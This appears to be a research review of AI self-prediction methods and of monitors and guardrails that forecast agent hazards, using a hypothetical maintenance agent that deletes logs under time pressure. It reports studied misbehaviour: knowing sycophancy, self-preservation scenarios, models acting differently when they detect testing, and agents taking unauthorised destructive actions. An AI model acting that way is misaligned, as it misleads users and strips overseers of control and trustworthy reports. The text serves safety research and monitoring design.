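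The training method also matters. Earlier studies used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. When Zeng and colleagues used it to teach Llama to predict how likely an edit is to change its answer, the model's average skill across the benchmark fell below its level before this training, because it answered other question types with gibberish. Reinforcement learning on the same question raised the average.

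### Longer conversations

Operators usually ask about longer episodes than a maths problem. Zeng and colleagues also trained models on multi-turn conversations built around 20 behaviours, such as self-preservation. Another language model played the user and, for eight of the behaviours, simulated the agent's tool outputs. A generator model then chose a point in the conversation and changed something there, such as an instruction, a user message or a tool output. The researchers replayed the rest of the conversation with the change, and a judge model scored how strongly the behaviour appeared, from 1 to 10. The model in training had to predict this score without seeing either the original or the changed conversation in full.

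Training on these examples alone raised average skill on the single-turn benchmark for Llama and GPT-OSS-20B but lowered it for Qwen3-8B. The result is hard to generalise from. Self-preservation and deliberately doing research badly are among the behaviours that matter most, but their scores were nearly all 1 or 2, so a model could do well by always predicting a low score. The benchmark also includes no tools, memory or long contexts, and Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that deployed systems may depend on all three.

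### Does a model learn about itself or about models?

If training gives a model access to its own workings, it should end up better at predicting itself than another model with the same training. Zeng and colleagues tested this by having models predict how likely an edit was to change a model's answer. Qwen3-8B, which started with much more skill than Llama, predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did. Qwen and GPT-OSS-20B started with fairly similar skill, and each predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. On Qwen's behaviour, Qwen scored 0.129 and GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.067. On GPT-OSS-20B's behaviour, GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.125 and Qwen scored 0.085. A model may therefore have some advantage in predicting itself, though a much more capable model may still predict it better.

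*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found a larger advantage on a narrower task. The researchers added a hint such as "Hint: B" to multiple-choice questions and asked models to predict whether removing it would change Qwen3-8B's answer, and to what. After training, Qwen got both parts right 83.4 per cent of the time, compared with 58.1 per cent for a Llama 3.1 8B trained on the same facts about Qwen. Before training, Qwen got both right only 8.9 per cent of the time. It predicted a change in 8.6 per cent of cases, although the researchers had selected the questions so that the answer changed in about half. Some of the gap between the trained models may reflect Qwen's greater ability rather than access to its own workings.

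Li and colleagues also trained models to explain what happens inside a network. In one task, they replaced some of Qwen's activations with activations from a different sentence and asked how its output would change. Qwen predicted the result exactly in 64.0 per cent of cases and Llama in 54.1 per cent. In another task, models described which inputs, such as the names of cities, activate a particular pattern inside Llama 3.1 8B. This task is relevant to the dispute over similar models because it included Llama 3 8B, a close relative. Llama 3 8B scored 77.0 out of 100, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.2 on its own patterns, a difference too small to be meaningful. Qwen scored 70.3, and even the much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored only 74.1 at best. On this task, any model with similar internals seems to have the advantage, not only the model itself.

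In these experiments, the researchers trained a copy of the model to explain the original, which they left unchanged. Strictly speaking, the copy explains the model as it was before this training. An operator benefits because the trained copy can answer questions about the original without changing how the original behaves. The copy would need retraining whenever the developer updated the original.

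The ability may not extend far beyond the trained question. Zeng and colleagues took the Qwen3-8B explainer that Li and colleagues had released and tested it on their own task, predicting a whole response. Its skill score was −0.377, far below the dummy predictor's.

### Reporting what a decision depends on

A forecast covers one situation, but a correct account of how a model weighs its options covers many. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make decisions for 100 characters, such as a Macbeth who buys flats. Every option had five attributes, and each character had a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute. The character chose the option with the higher total,

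V = Σ ω_i o_i,

where ω_i is the weight of attribute i and o_i is the option's value on that attribute. Suppose Macbeth gives natural light a weight of 80 and ceiling height a weight of −40. A flat scoring 0.9 for light and 0.5 for height has a total of 52, and one scoring 0.6 and 0.2 has a total of 40, so he chooses the first. Anyone who knows the weights can also work out what would reverse the choice. If the first flat's score for light fell below 0.75, he would choose the second.

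The models trained on 50 choices per character but never saw the weights. Plunkett and colleagues used a new set of choices to estimate the weights the models had learned, then asked the models to report the weights in fresh contexts. The reported weights correlated with the learned ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. For the original models, which had not trained on the choices, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about flats does not explain the result.

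The researchers then trained the models to report the weights of half the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75, close to 0.80, the highest correlation Plunkett and colleagues know of for people. The training also helped with 100 new characters whose preferences the models had to supply themselves, raising the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in GPT-4o mini.

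This is better evidence of transfer than most of Zeng and colleagues' results, though the new decisions had the same form as the old ones. Each prompt listed the five attributes, and the model only had to report how much each one mattered. The maintenance agent with the full disk would have to work out for itself which features of the situation affect its choice. General knowledge of what people want could also explain the result for new characters more simply, by shaping both the choices and the reports.

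Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models introspect. Learning the preferences may also have taught the models to state them without examining how they decide. An operator could still use such reports while they are accurate, but later training might make them wrong by changing the model's choices without changing its descriptions of them.

### Running a copy instead of asking

A model can get an answer about its own behaviour without special training if its software lets it send a prompt to a copy of itself in a fresh context. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) compares this method with asking the model to imagine the situation, using the question of what a model would decide about a person if it did not know the person's race and gender.

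They adapted 65 scenarios from a dataset that Tamkin and colleagues had used in earlier research. Each calls for a yes or no, such as whether to approve a loan. Combining two genders with four racial groups gave 520 prompts. Another 65 prompts left out race and gender and used "they" throughout. The researchers measured each decision as

L = ln [P(yes) / P(no)],

the logarithm of the odds of "yes", and calculated how far it was from the decision on the version without race and gender. The models were Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and GPT-4.1.

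| What the model had to do | Average gap, Qwen2.5-7B | Average gap, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Decide, with no further instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Decide without discriminating | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Consider only a version without them, given later in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |
| Decide as if it had never known them | 5.46 | 9.24 |

A gap of 3.85 multiplies or divides the odds by about 47, enough to turn an even chance of "yes" into 98 per cent. The gap doesn't always change the decision, because a model already almost certain to say yes may stay that way. But every instruction moved the models further from what they would have decided without the information, and asking them to imagine not knowing it moved them furthest. The instructions did reduce some of the average differences between groups, so a tester who checked only those averages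 would have missed the effect on individual decisions.

When the models were given a tool for querying a copy of themselves, they used it only some of the time. Qwen used it in 30 per cent of cases and GPT-4.1 in 24 per cent when told to ignore race and gender. The models almost never used the tool when told not to discriminate. They also made mistakes in the prompts they wrote for the copy. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 still included gendered pronouns in 33 per cent of its prompts, and Qwen in 78 per cent. Some prompts left out the question, as if the copy could read the original conversation.

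Christian and Mazor therefore also gave the models the copy's response to a correctly edited prompt. Both models mostly adopted it, and their decisions came closer to the blinded ones than under any other method, with no significant bias for or against any group. The improvement came from seeing how the copy actually behaved, which the models had been unable to work out by imagining it.

A second experiment used 60 disputes, such as one between flatmates over washing up. The model read both sides' accounts, with one side labelled as the user's, and said which side it supported. Swapping the labels shifted the log odds towards the user's side by an average of 16.10 for Qwen and 9.34 for GPT-4.1. Telling GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic produced a bias of 5.94 against the user. A copy of the model that saw the parties only as "Person D" and "Person Q" could not be biased towards the user, and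 GPT-4.1 accepted the copy's verdict 79 per cent of the time. However, it accepted verdicts that favoured the user more often (83 per cent) than those that did not (76 per cent).

Christian and Mazor interpret this difference as knowing sycophancy, because the model had access to the unbiased verdict. Another possibility is that the label "my side" was still in the context and influenced the final answer as it had before. Either way, the log records both the copy's verdict and the decision to overrule it, so an operator can see the discrepancy. An operator who wants only the blinded decision can take it from the copy.

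### What a copy needs in order to be informative

The copy has to face the same situation as the original. The models left in pronouns even when making a simple edit, removing race and gender from a paragraph. To learn what the maintenance agent would do if the administrator didn't reply, a tester would have to reproduce its instructions, its harness, the files on the disk and the unanswered messages. Details that look irrelevant can matter, as when Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more under a different name. If the situation has not happened yet, the tester must also guess some of its details.

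Rare conduct requires many runs. If an agent does something harmful with probability p in each independent run, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is

P(seen) = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p = 0.001 and n = 1,000, this is 1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.63. A tester who runs the copy a thousand times has a 37 per cent chance of never seeing behaviour that would occur about a thousand times in a million deployments. Raising the chance of seeing it to 95 per cent takes about 3,000 runs. Measurements based on five samples, like those in the examples from Zeng and colleagues, would miss such behaviour 99.5 per cent of the time. A model trained on them would nearly always learn to forecast zero.

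Testers need fewer runs if they know which circumstances lead to the harm. Suppose the maintenance agent finds its compression unfinished just before two o'clock on one night in 500, and then deletes the logs half the time. The probability of a deletion on any given night is 0.001. But if the tester starts every run at that point, five runs have a 97 per cent chance of showing a deletion. Testers can do this by replaying a conversation from a chosen turn, as in the multi-turn training examples. It is hard to know where to start, but a model's own forecast could help identify dangerous circumstances to try, even if its estimates of how often they lead to harm are poor.

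An agent that acts over many steps also needs an environment that responds realistically. On a simulated server, deleting files has to free space and compressing them has to take a plausible length of time. If the simulated compression finishes at once, the copy never comes under time pressure, and the test doesn't cover the case that worried the operator. If the responses look artificial, the copy may behave as it does in tests rather than as it would in real use. Connecting the copy to the real server would solve both problems, but it could then delete the real logs. If the agent has to build the simulation from its own beliefs about the server, the test will contain any mistakes in those beliefs.

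## Are there limits on what any system can predict about itself?

Some philosophers and physicists argue that any system would sometimes fail to predict itself, however good the methods. They point out that a forecast can change the behaviour it describes, that a system has limited time and memory for modelling itself, and that an agent in the middle of a choice may be unable to predict what it will choose. Better methods could fix other problems, such as poor training that makes a model predict its own behaviour badly, or a copy that misleads a tester who puts it in the wrong situation.

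### Forecasts that make themselves false

Suppose the maintenance agent with the full disk can only delete or compress the logs, and has an odd instruction to read a forecast of its action and then do the other thing. The argument from self-reference runs:

1. The agent learns the forecast before it acts.
2. It compresses if the forecast is "delete", and deletes if the forecast is "compress".
3. A definite forecast has to name one of the two.
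4. Every definite forecast is therefore false.

*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) gives the example of Bob, who sees a machine's prediction of what he will do and does the opposite. Even a forecaster who knew exactly how Bob responds to each forecast could not announce a true one. The same difficulty arises if Bob makes the prediction himself.

Donald MacKay, a British physicist turned neuroscientist, argued in 1960 that telling people a forecast of their decision can invalidate it even if they aren't trying to defy it. A scientist might work out a person's next decision from a complete description of their brain, but if the person comes to believe the forecast, their brain is no longer in the state described. The scientist might find a forecast that would come true if the person believed it, but a person who disbelieved it would be in a different state again and might decide otherwise.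 MacKay concluded that, before the decision, the person would never be wrong to reject a forecast of it. An onlooker who keeps the forecast private could still be right every time.

Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, proved more generally that for any device that predicts, observes or remembers, there is at least one question it cannot answer reliably. He treats such a device as having a set-up, which includes the question put to it, and a yes-or-no conclusion. The device can answer a question reliably if some set-up guarantees the correct conclusion. No set-up does so for the question "Will your conclusion be no?", because a conclusion of no makes the true answer yes, and vice versa. Putting the correct answer into the device's program beforehand would not help.

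The proof doesn't depend on chaos, quantum randomness or a shortage of computing power. But it shows only that for each device there is some question it cannot answer, and Wolpert also shows that for any one question there is some device that can answer it. A second device might therefore predict what the first cannot. In *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017), he considers adding a second predictor for the cases where the first fails, and an overseer to choose between them. The combination is itself a device, so there is some question it cannot answer either.

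Two devices also cannot both predict each other reliably if people can set them up independently. Someone could set up the first to match the second's conclusion and the second to contradict the first's, and they could not both succeed. A monitor might still reliably predict an agent's conclusions, provided the agent cannot reliably predict the monitor's.

### Forecasts that allow for their own effect

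Wolpert rejects a claim from earlier, informal work that a prediction cannot account for the effect of its subject learning about it, citing adaptive control theory as a counterexample. A forecaster can often account for this effect by announcing a probability instead of a definite action.

Let p be the announced chance that the agent will compress the logs, and f(p) the actual chance once it has read the announcement. Suppose

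f(p) = 0.9 − 0.6p.

This agent is mildly contrarian. It compresses 90 per cent of the time if the forecast is "never" and 30 per cent of the time if the forecast is "always". If the forecaster announces 90 per cent, the actual chance drops to 36 per cent. Announcing 36 per cent raises it to 68.4 per cent, and announcing 68.4 per cent lowers it to about 49. A consistent forecast has to satisfy p = f(p):

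p = 0.9 − 0.6p, so 1.6p = 0.9 and p = 0.5625.

If the forecaster announces 56.25 per cent, the agent compresses 56.25 per cent of the time. The repeated corrections above converge on this value because each one reduces the error to 0.6 times its previous size.

Such a point always exists if f is continuous, meaning that it has no jumps, and both p and f(p) lie between 0 and 1. The difference f(p) − p is at least 0 at p = 0, because f(0) cannot be negative, and at most 0 at p = 1, because f(1) cannot exceed 1. Since the difference is also continuous, it must equal 0 at some p from 0 to 1, and there f(p) = p.

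If f jumps, there may be no such point. Suppose the agent always compresses when the forecast chance of compression is below 50 per cent, and always deletes otherwise. The chance of compression is then 100 per cent for every forecast below 50 per cent and 0 for every other forecast, so no forecast is correct. If the agent instead tossed a fair coin when the forecast was exactly 50 per cent, that forecast would be correct, even though f would still jump.

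A language model may not respond smoothly to forecasts. It processes them as text, so "51 per cent" might have a very different effect from "49 per cent". At a sampling temperature of zero, a model in principle always takes its most probable option, so f(p) can only be 0 or 1, and any change between them is a jump. Rounding is less of a problem. In the first example, a forecaster limited to whole percentages could announce 56, and the agent would compress 56.4 per cent of the time.

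Some agents may move towards a forecast instead of away from it, as the models tested by Kocielnik and colleagues seemed to do after answering questions about their intentions. Several different forecasts may then be correct once announced. For example, if an agent acts with probability f(p) = 3p² − 2p³ after hearing a forecast of p, forecasts of 0, 50 and 100 per cent are all correct. A forecaster could announce "never" or "always" and be accurate either way, so the choice of forecast would in effect determine what the agent does.

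The simplest solution is to hide the forecast from the agent, as testers do when they use fresh contexts. The predictor would still be unable to answer Wolpert's question correctly, because the question is about the predictor's own conclusion, but operators have little reason to ask it.

### Simulating oneself from the inside

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in 1950 that no calculating machine inside the world could, even in principle, predict everything in it to any required accuracy. One difficulty was that the machine could never have a complete and current description of its own state, because recording and processing the description would change that state. A London Review of Books review of *The Open Universe*, Popper's later book on the subject, calls this a reasonable argument that no calculator can predict its own future. The argument counts against complete self-prediction, but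 a machine might still predict many particular things about itself, such as whether it will delete some logs.

A related claim is that no system can, in general, run a full simulation of itself, within itself, faster than it runs. A simple regress supports this. Suppose an agent takes ten seconds to act and spends the first five on a complete, step-by-step simulation of all ten. The simulated agent must also start by simulating itself, and so must the agent inside that simulation, without end. A machine that takes a finite number of steps cannot finish the task. Popper's point about self-description doesn't establish the claim. Neither does Wolpert's theorem, since it applies even to devices with unlimited computing power.

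Memory also limits how fully a system can represent itself. A system with three bits of memory has eight possible states. If it keeps one bit free for other work, the remaining two can represent only four states, so some of the eight must share a description. In general, a part with M bits can distinguish 2^M states, fewer than the 2^N states of the whole N-bit system.

These arguments assume that the simulation reproduces every detail, but few forecasts need that. A program that adds the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 one at a time takes about a million steps, but anyone can find its output from the formula n(n + 1)/2. Similarly, a rule such as "it deletes the logs if less than 20 minutes remain" might predict the maintenance agent well without reproducing any of its computation.

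No shortcut can predict what every program will do. If one could, someone could write a program that applied the shortcut to itself and then did the opposite of what it predicted. A coarse model can also leave out details that matter near a decision boundary. If it rounds compression times to the nearest half hour, it may miss the ten minutes that decide whether the agent deletes the logs. Some physical systems may have a more extreme version of this problem. Popper used a result of the mathematician Jacques Hadamard to argue that in these systems, a vanishingly small difference at the start can produce an indefinitely large one later.

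The regress also assumes that the simulation runs inside the system it simulates. A tester can avoid the regress by running a separate copy beforehand, which is easier with a language model than with Popper's machine. Because the model keeps nothing between calls, a copy with the same weights and input text starts from the same state. The copy then acts, and no part of it has to contain a description of the whole.

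The regress returns if the agent has an instruction to run a copy of itself before every decision. A faithful copy would have the same instruction and start another copy, and so on. The operator has to stop the chain somewhere, for instance by taking the tool away from the first copy. That copy faces a slightly different situation from the original, and the difference might affect its choice.

### Choosing and predicting at the same time

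The philosophers Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn argued that an agent deciding between options should not assign probabilities to choosing each one. In Levi's phrase, deliberation crowds out prediction. Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?*, distinguishes a weak version of the thesis, which rules out certainty about which option the agent will choose, from a strong version, which rules out assigning any probability to the choice.

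Both arguments rely on a standard way of measuring belief through bets. Suppose a bet pays 200 units if an event happens. Someone who is equally willing to buy or sell that bet for 90 units treats the event as having a probability of 90/200 = 0.45.

Spohn argued in 1977 that this method fails for one's own options. Suppose a diner is choosing between red and white wine and values the red at 10 units more. If a bet on white costs 5 and pays 20, the net gain is 15, so the diner buys the bet and orders white. If it costs 2 and pays 8, the net gain is only 6, so the diner refuses the bet and orders red. Both bets cost a quarter of what they pay, but the diner decides by the size of the gain. The diner's willingness to bet therefore doesn't reveal any probability of choosing white.

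Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, sets out a different argument. Applied to the same diner, it runs:

1. The diner prefers red and has full control over the choice.
2. The diner should therefore pay any price up to 100 for a bet that pays 100 if they order red, because they can buy the bet and then order red.
3. If betting prices measure probabilities, the diner must be certain of ordering red.
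4. Someone who is certain of ordering red no longer regards white as a serious possibility, so white is not an option.
5. The only options are then the ones the diner would rationally choose, and principles of rational choice have nothing to rule out.

Levi finds the last step unacceptable and concludes that deliberating agents should not assign such probabilities. He argues that these probabilities cannot help an agent calculate how good each option is and are therefore useless in deliberation, though he does not think that having them is incoherent.

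Rabinowicz replies that offering the diner a bet on white changes how likely the diner is to order it, so the bet can't measure the probability that existed before the offer. That doesn't show there was no such probability. He also objects that someone who doubts they will go through with an action may reasonably be wary of betting on it. Levi answers that there is no room for such doubt, because the option on offer is to take the bet and perform the action together. This assumes that a decision reliably leads to the action. Language models can state the right procedure and then fail to follow it, so Levi's argument is weaker for agents like these, whose behaviour is also harder to predict.

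The philosopher James Joyce, in *Levi on causal decision theory* (2002), argues that beliefs about one's own acts are essential to agency. Liu and Price (2019) explain his account in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*. When a diner is choosing a wine, their confidence that they will decide on red rises or falls with how attractive red seems. Under the right conditions, a belief about one's own decision makes itself true, so gaining confidence in it also provides evidence for it. For most other beliefs, becoming more confident because the outcome seems attractive would be wishful thinking. Joyce agrees that "I am likely to do this, so I should" is always bad reasoning, but he thinks agents can avoid it by leaving an act's probability out of the calculation of its value, and can still assign that probability.

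The strong thesis has odd consequences, and Hájek describes some of them in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*. A diner who thought all afternoon that they were as likely to order red wine as white would have to stop assigning a probability to ordering red when they started deliberating, then assign one again when they decided. Yet even while deliberating, the diner can surely judge that they are more likely to order red wine than to drink a shot of petrol.

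Liu and Price think much of the dispute is about words. Joyce counts an intention as partly a belief about what one will do, whereas Levi's side keeps intentions and beliefs separate. Both sides can accept that someone making a choice may set aside evidence about what they are likely to choose. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) illustrates the difference between predicting and deciding with a volunteer who has a brain chip that controls their thoughts. When the experimenters say they will send the volunteer for a walk at lunchtime, the volunteer can predict the walk from that evidence without having decided to take it. A decision also gives someone a view of their future, but one based on reasons for acting.

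Even if Levi is right, a separate predictor can forecast the choice while the agent makes it. Liu and Price imagine a digital assistant that estimates its owner's next actions from purchases and restaurant bookings. Rabinowicz suggests that, similarly, one part of a mind could make predictions while another makes choices. Software can do this by sending the question to a copy of the model and withholding the copy's answer from the agent.

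### Hypothetical questions and live choices

The thesis about deliberation concerns only a choice an agent is making now. Levi allows people to assign probabilities to choices they will face later, and Joyce lets them ignore evidence only in their present deliberation. An agent asked a week ahead what it would do if the administrator didn't reply can therefore give a probability without contradicting either philosopher.

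The same applies to an agent estimating the risk of compressing the logs, since deleting them later would be its own future choice. The agent might treat a high estimate as a reason not to start compressing, or it might resolve not to delete the logs later, but predicting that it will delete them doesn't give it permission to do so. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) rejects a complete ban on basing decisions on self-predictions, but holds that what a fully rational and strong-willed agent would do still carries some weight for agents who fall short of that ideal.

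Self-reference can also affect hypothetical forecasts, but only if the forecast reaches the agent that acts. For example, if a harness saved the agent's answer in a memory file and loaded it a week later, the forecaster would have to allow for the answer's effect. Limits on memory and computing power apply to both kinds of forecast. But there is usually time to run a copy for a hypothetical question, even if the copy is as slow as the original, whereas an agent with an hour before the backup may not have time for enough runs.

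If the administrator asks the agent at one o'clock what it is about to do, all three arguments apply. An answer such as "I will compress them" is best understood as announcing a decision, and its value depends on whether the agent carries out that decision.

None of these limits explains why GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro mispredicted their answers to the problem about Grace's and Alex's weights. The models predicted and answered in separate sessions, the answer was a single number, and neither model was choosing an answer when it made its prediction, so the three arguments don't rule out a self-model that would have predicted correctly.

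## How could a system foresee hazards across possible futures?

An agent that could predict its own behaviour would also be better able to foresee hazards. A hazard is a state, or a transition between states, that can lead to harm. For the maintenance agent with the full disk, the harm is losing the logs, and one hazard is reaching ten to two with the compression half finished, when nothing is lost yet but the agent may be about to delete the logs.

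Foreseeing a later hazard is harder than recognising a present one. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that finds an internal file, moves it into a workspace folder and later creates a public sharing link. The paper defines the first hazard step as the earliest step whose proposed action would cause a concrete hazardous outcome or transition. In this example, that step is creating the link. A guardrail, software that checks an agent's actions before they take effect, can recognise the hazard at that step from the action and the history. To foresee it, the guardrail would have to flag the hazard when the agent moves the file. But the move is harmless if the agent never shares the file, so the guardrail has to predict what the agent will do next. An agent that checks its own plans has to predict its own later actions in the same way.

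### One night as a tree

The disk-space example, in which all the numbers are invented, shows how much can depend on that prediction. Suppose that permanently losing the logs costs the company 100 units and missing one night's backup costs 20. As before, compression is too slow on 30 per cent of nights, and the agent then deletes the logs 80 per cent of the time. If the agent waits for the administrator, it gets a reply in time on 20 per cent of nights. On the other nights, it leaves the disk alone and the backup fails.

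| First choice | What follows | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | The logs are gone and the backup runs | 1 | 100 |
| Compress | Compression finishes and the backup runs | 0.7 | 0 |
| Compress | Time runs short and the agent deletes the logs | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 | 100 |
| Compress | Time runs short, the agent keeps the logs and the backup fails | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 | 20 |
| Wait | The administrator replies and the backup runs | 0.2 | 0 |
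| Wait | Nobody replies and the backup fails | 0.8 | 20 |

The expected loss of an option is the sum of its possible losses, each multiplied by its probability:

delete: 1 × 100 = 100

compress: 0.24 × 100 + 0.06 × 20 = 25.2

wait: 0.8 × 20 = 16

Waiting is the best option and deleting the worst. If the agent wrongly forecasts that it would never delete logs without permission, its tree will show a missed backup on every night when time runs short. It will then calculate the expected loss from compressing as only 0.3 × 20 = 6, and compressing will look better than waiting, although its true expected loss is still 25.2.

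If d is the chance that the agent deletes the logs when time runs short, the expected loss from compressing is

0.3 × [100d + 20(1 − d)] = 6 + 24d.

This is below 16 only if d is less than about 42 per cent. A rough forecast of d is therefore enough for the agent to choose correctly, as long as the forecast falls on the right side of that figure. The models in *Strangers to Themselves* made much larger errors than this allows when they forecast their own harmful behaviour.

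Estimating the loss from waiting also requires the agent to predict its own behaviour. If there were a 50% chance that it would stop waiting at 1:55 and delete the logs, the expected loss from waiting would be 0.8 × (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20) = 48, and compressing would become the best option.

An accurate forecast can also suggest an option that isn't in the table. An agent that expects to delete the logs under time pressure could ask its harness to block the delete command until morning, and then start compressing. That would reduce the expected loss to 6.

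### What an average leaves out

The 20 units for a missed backup may themselves be an average. Suppose a missed backup usually costs 10 units of the administrator's time, but one time in 1,000 the disk fails before the next backup and the company loses data worth 10,000. Then

0.999 × 10 + 0.001 × 10,000 = 19.99.

An expected loss of 20 could therefore mean a guaranteed nuisance or a small chance of disaster, and a company that could not survive the disaster would want to know which. The average also depends heavily on how likely the rare event is. If the disk failed one time in 100, the expected loss from a missed backup would be about 110, but a few dozen nights of records would not reveal the higher failure rate.

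A worst-case rule ignores probabilities and chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Compressing and waiting can both end with a missed backup and a failed disk, a loss of 10,000, while the loss from deleting is never more than 100. The rule therefore chooses deletion to avoid a very unlikely loss, even though deletion has the highest expected loss.

A threshold rule excludes any option whose chance of catastrophe exceeds a limit, then picks the option with the lowest expected loss from the rest. The chance of losing the data is 0.8 × 0.001 = 0.0008 for waiting and 0.06 × 0.001 = 0.00006 for compressing. With a limit of 1 in 10,000, the rule excludes waiting and selects compressing, but it selects waiting if the limit is 1 in 1,000. An operator has to set the limit, because even a good forecast does not determine what it should be.

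An agent that wrongly predicts its own behaviour can also choose badly under this rule. If it believes it would never delete the logs, it calculates a 3 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe from compressing. With a limit of 1 in 10,000, it would have to rule out compressing as well as waiting, and so would delete the logs immediately.

### Hazards that people list in advance

A real system needs a source for its branches and probabilities. Engineers have long worked out the branches by hand before a system runs. In failure modes and effects analysis, which the US military introduced in the 1940s, a team asks how each part of a system could fail and what would follow. The team rates each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, for frequency and for how hard it is to detect, then multiplies the ratings. A compression job that overruns might score 6 × 4 × 3 = 72. The team addresses the failures with the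 highest scores first.

This method can miss accidents in which every part works. If the agent deletes the logs at five to two, the compression tool, the delete command and the backup have all worked as intended. Systems-theoretic process analysis, which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, starts from the losses an organisation wants to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. Analysts map what controls each process. For every command, they ask when it would be dangerous to give it, withhold it, give it at the wrong time, stop it too soon or continue it too long. They then look for causes, including false beliefs the controller might hold. For the maintenance agent, they might identify "deletes the logs when no other copy exists" as a danger and a wrong estimate of the compression time as one cause.

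Neither method needs records of past accidents, so analysts can consider situations that have never occurred, but only those that someone on the team thinks of. Their list of hazards may include deletion under time pressure without indicating how likely this particular agent is to do it.

### Robots that simulate their next action

In the 2010s, the roboticist Alan Winfield and his colleagues moved some of this work into the machine by giving small wheeled robots an internal simulator of the robot, its control program and its surroundings. Before moving, the robot simulated several possible next actions a few seconds ahead and used the results to avoid dangerous ones. In one experiment, a second robot stood in for a person heading towards a hole in the floor, and the first robot moved to intercept it. When two stand-ins headed for the hole, the robot sometimes switched between them for so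 long that both fell in.

A gap in the robot's self-model may help explain this. Each simulation followed a chosen action through to its result, but the real robot chose again a moment later and could pick a different action. A robot like this also cannot foresee anything its simulator leaves out. If the simulated people always walk in straight lines, the robot will not predict that a real person will turn round. A floor with a hole in it is far easier to simulate than a company's server and the people who rely on it.

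### Counting what the agent has done before

An agent's past runs can supply both the branches and their probabilities. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, build a monitor in four steps:

1. An expert chooses yes-or-no facts that matter for safety. For a household robot that must not leave a hot stove unattended, these are whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away too long.
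2. The monitor reduces each moment of the recorded runs to a combination of these facts, called a state, and counts how often each state follows another.
3. It converts the counts into probabilities with P(j | i) = (n_ij + 1) / (n_i + k_i). Here n_ij is the number of moves from state i to state j, n_i is the number of all moves from i, and k_i is the number of different moves from i that the expert considers possible.
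4. While the agent runs, the monitor calculates the chance that it will never reach an unsafe state from the current one. If this chance falls below a threshold θ, the monitor intervenes.

The added 1 prevents the monitor from treating a move as impossible because it is missing from the records. If the maintenance agent could either keep or delete the logs, and kept them on all eight recorded nights when it ran short of time, the probability of deletion would still be (0 + 1) / (8 + 2) = 0.1.

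Under the tree's probabilities, the chance of keeping the logs is 0.76 when compression starts and 0.2 once time has run short. A monitor with θ set to 0.9 would intervene at the start, while one with θ set to 0.7 would wait until time had run short. This forecast is based on counts of what the agent did, so it doesn't require asking the agent to predict its own behaviour.

Wang and colleagues tested the monitor on a simulated household robot run by GPT-4o mini, using 30 recorded runs per task. Without the monitor, 40.6 per cent of runs were unsafe and the robot completed 59.4 per cent of tasks. Stopping the robot whenever its chance of staying safe fell below 0.9 cut unsafe runs to 2.6 per cent, but also cut completed tasks to 10.4 per cent. Warning the robot and letting it choose again gave a better balance, with 14.1 per cent of runs unsafe and 47.7 per cent of tasks completed.

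They also tested it in a driving simulator whose software uses no language model. The monitor warned of every violation. In one scenario it did so 38.66 seconds ahead with θ at 0.7, but at that setting it also raised false alarms in all the safe runs. With θ at 0.3 it raised no false alarms, but three of its seven warnings came less than a second ahead. Thirty runs are too few for a formal guarantee. By the paper's calculation, it would take at least 185 runs in the driving scenarios and 530 for the household tasks to be 95 per cent confident that an estimate is within 0.1 of the truth.

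The monitor can detect only hazards that its chosen facts describe. If they leave out whether another copy of the logs exists, the monitor cannot distinguish a night with a copy from a night without one. It also assumes the future depends only on the current state, so earlier events affect its predictions only if one of the facts records them. Counts collected before an update to the agent describe the old version.

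### Asking a language model what will happen

A language model has learned from descriptions of far more accidents than one agent's records contain, so it might predict a hazard that those records don't include. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to check agents that operate a computer through its screen. In one example, an agent changes the computer's main Python installation to get a project running. The project then runs, but other software that depends on the original version breaks.

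The checking model receives the task, the agent's plan and recent steps, a text version of the screen, the proposed action and a list of safety rules. It describes what will change on the screen immediately and how the action will affect the task later, including anything irreversible. It then lists the rules that the action would break, and a formula converts these into a risk score. If the score is too high, the agent receives an explanation and must revise its plan and propose another action. Chen and colleagues do not have the model predict later steps one by one, because they consider such chains of predictions unreliable.

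With GPT-4o as the agent and Qwen3-Max as the checking model, the agent's rate of compliance with the rules rose from 87 to 99 per cent of tasks on the OS-Harm benchmark and from 54.8 to 97.6 per cent on the WASP benchmark. These gains are weak evidence of long-range foresight, since Chen and colleagues class all the attacks in WASP as short-term risks. They class 44 OS-Harm tasks as long-term risks, and compliance on those rose from 93.2 to 100 per cent, a difference of three tasks. Compliance also reached 100 per cent with a general safety reminder in the agent's prompt, but the agent then completed only one of the tasks. The checks nearly doubled the amount of text processed per task and tripled the time taken.

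Lin and colleagues later compared SafePred with their own system on SafetyDrift, a benchmark in which risk builds up over several steps. SafePred flagged 37.0 per cent of the unsafe runs and 44.4 per cent of the safe ones. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) also reports that giving predictions a larger role does not steadily improve safety.

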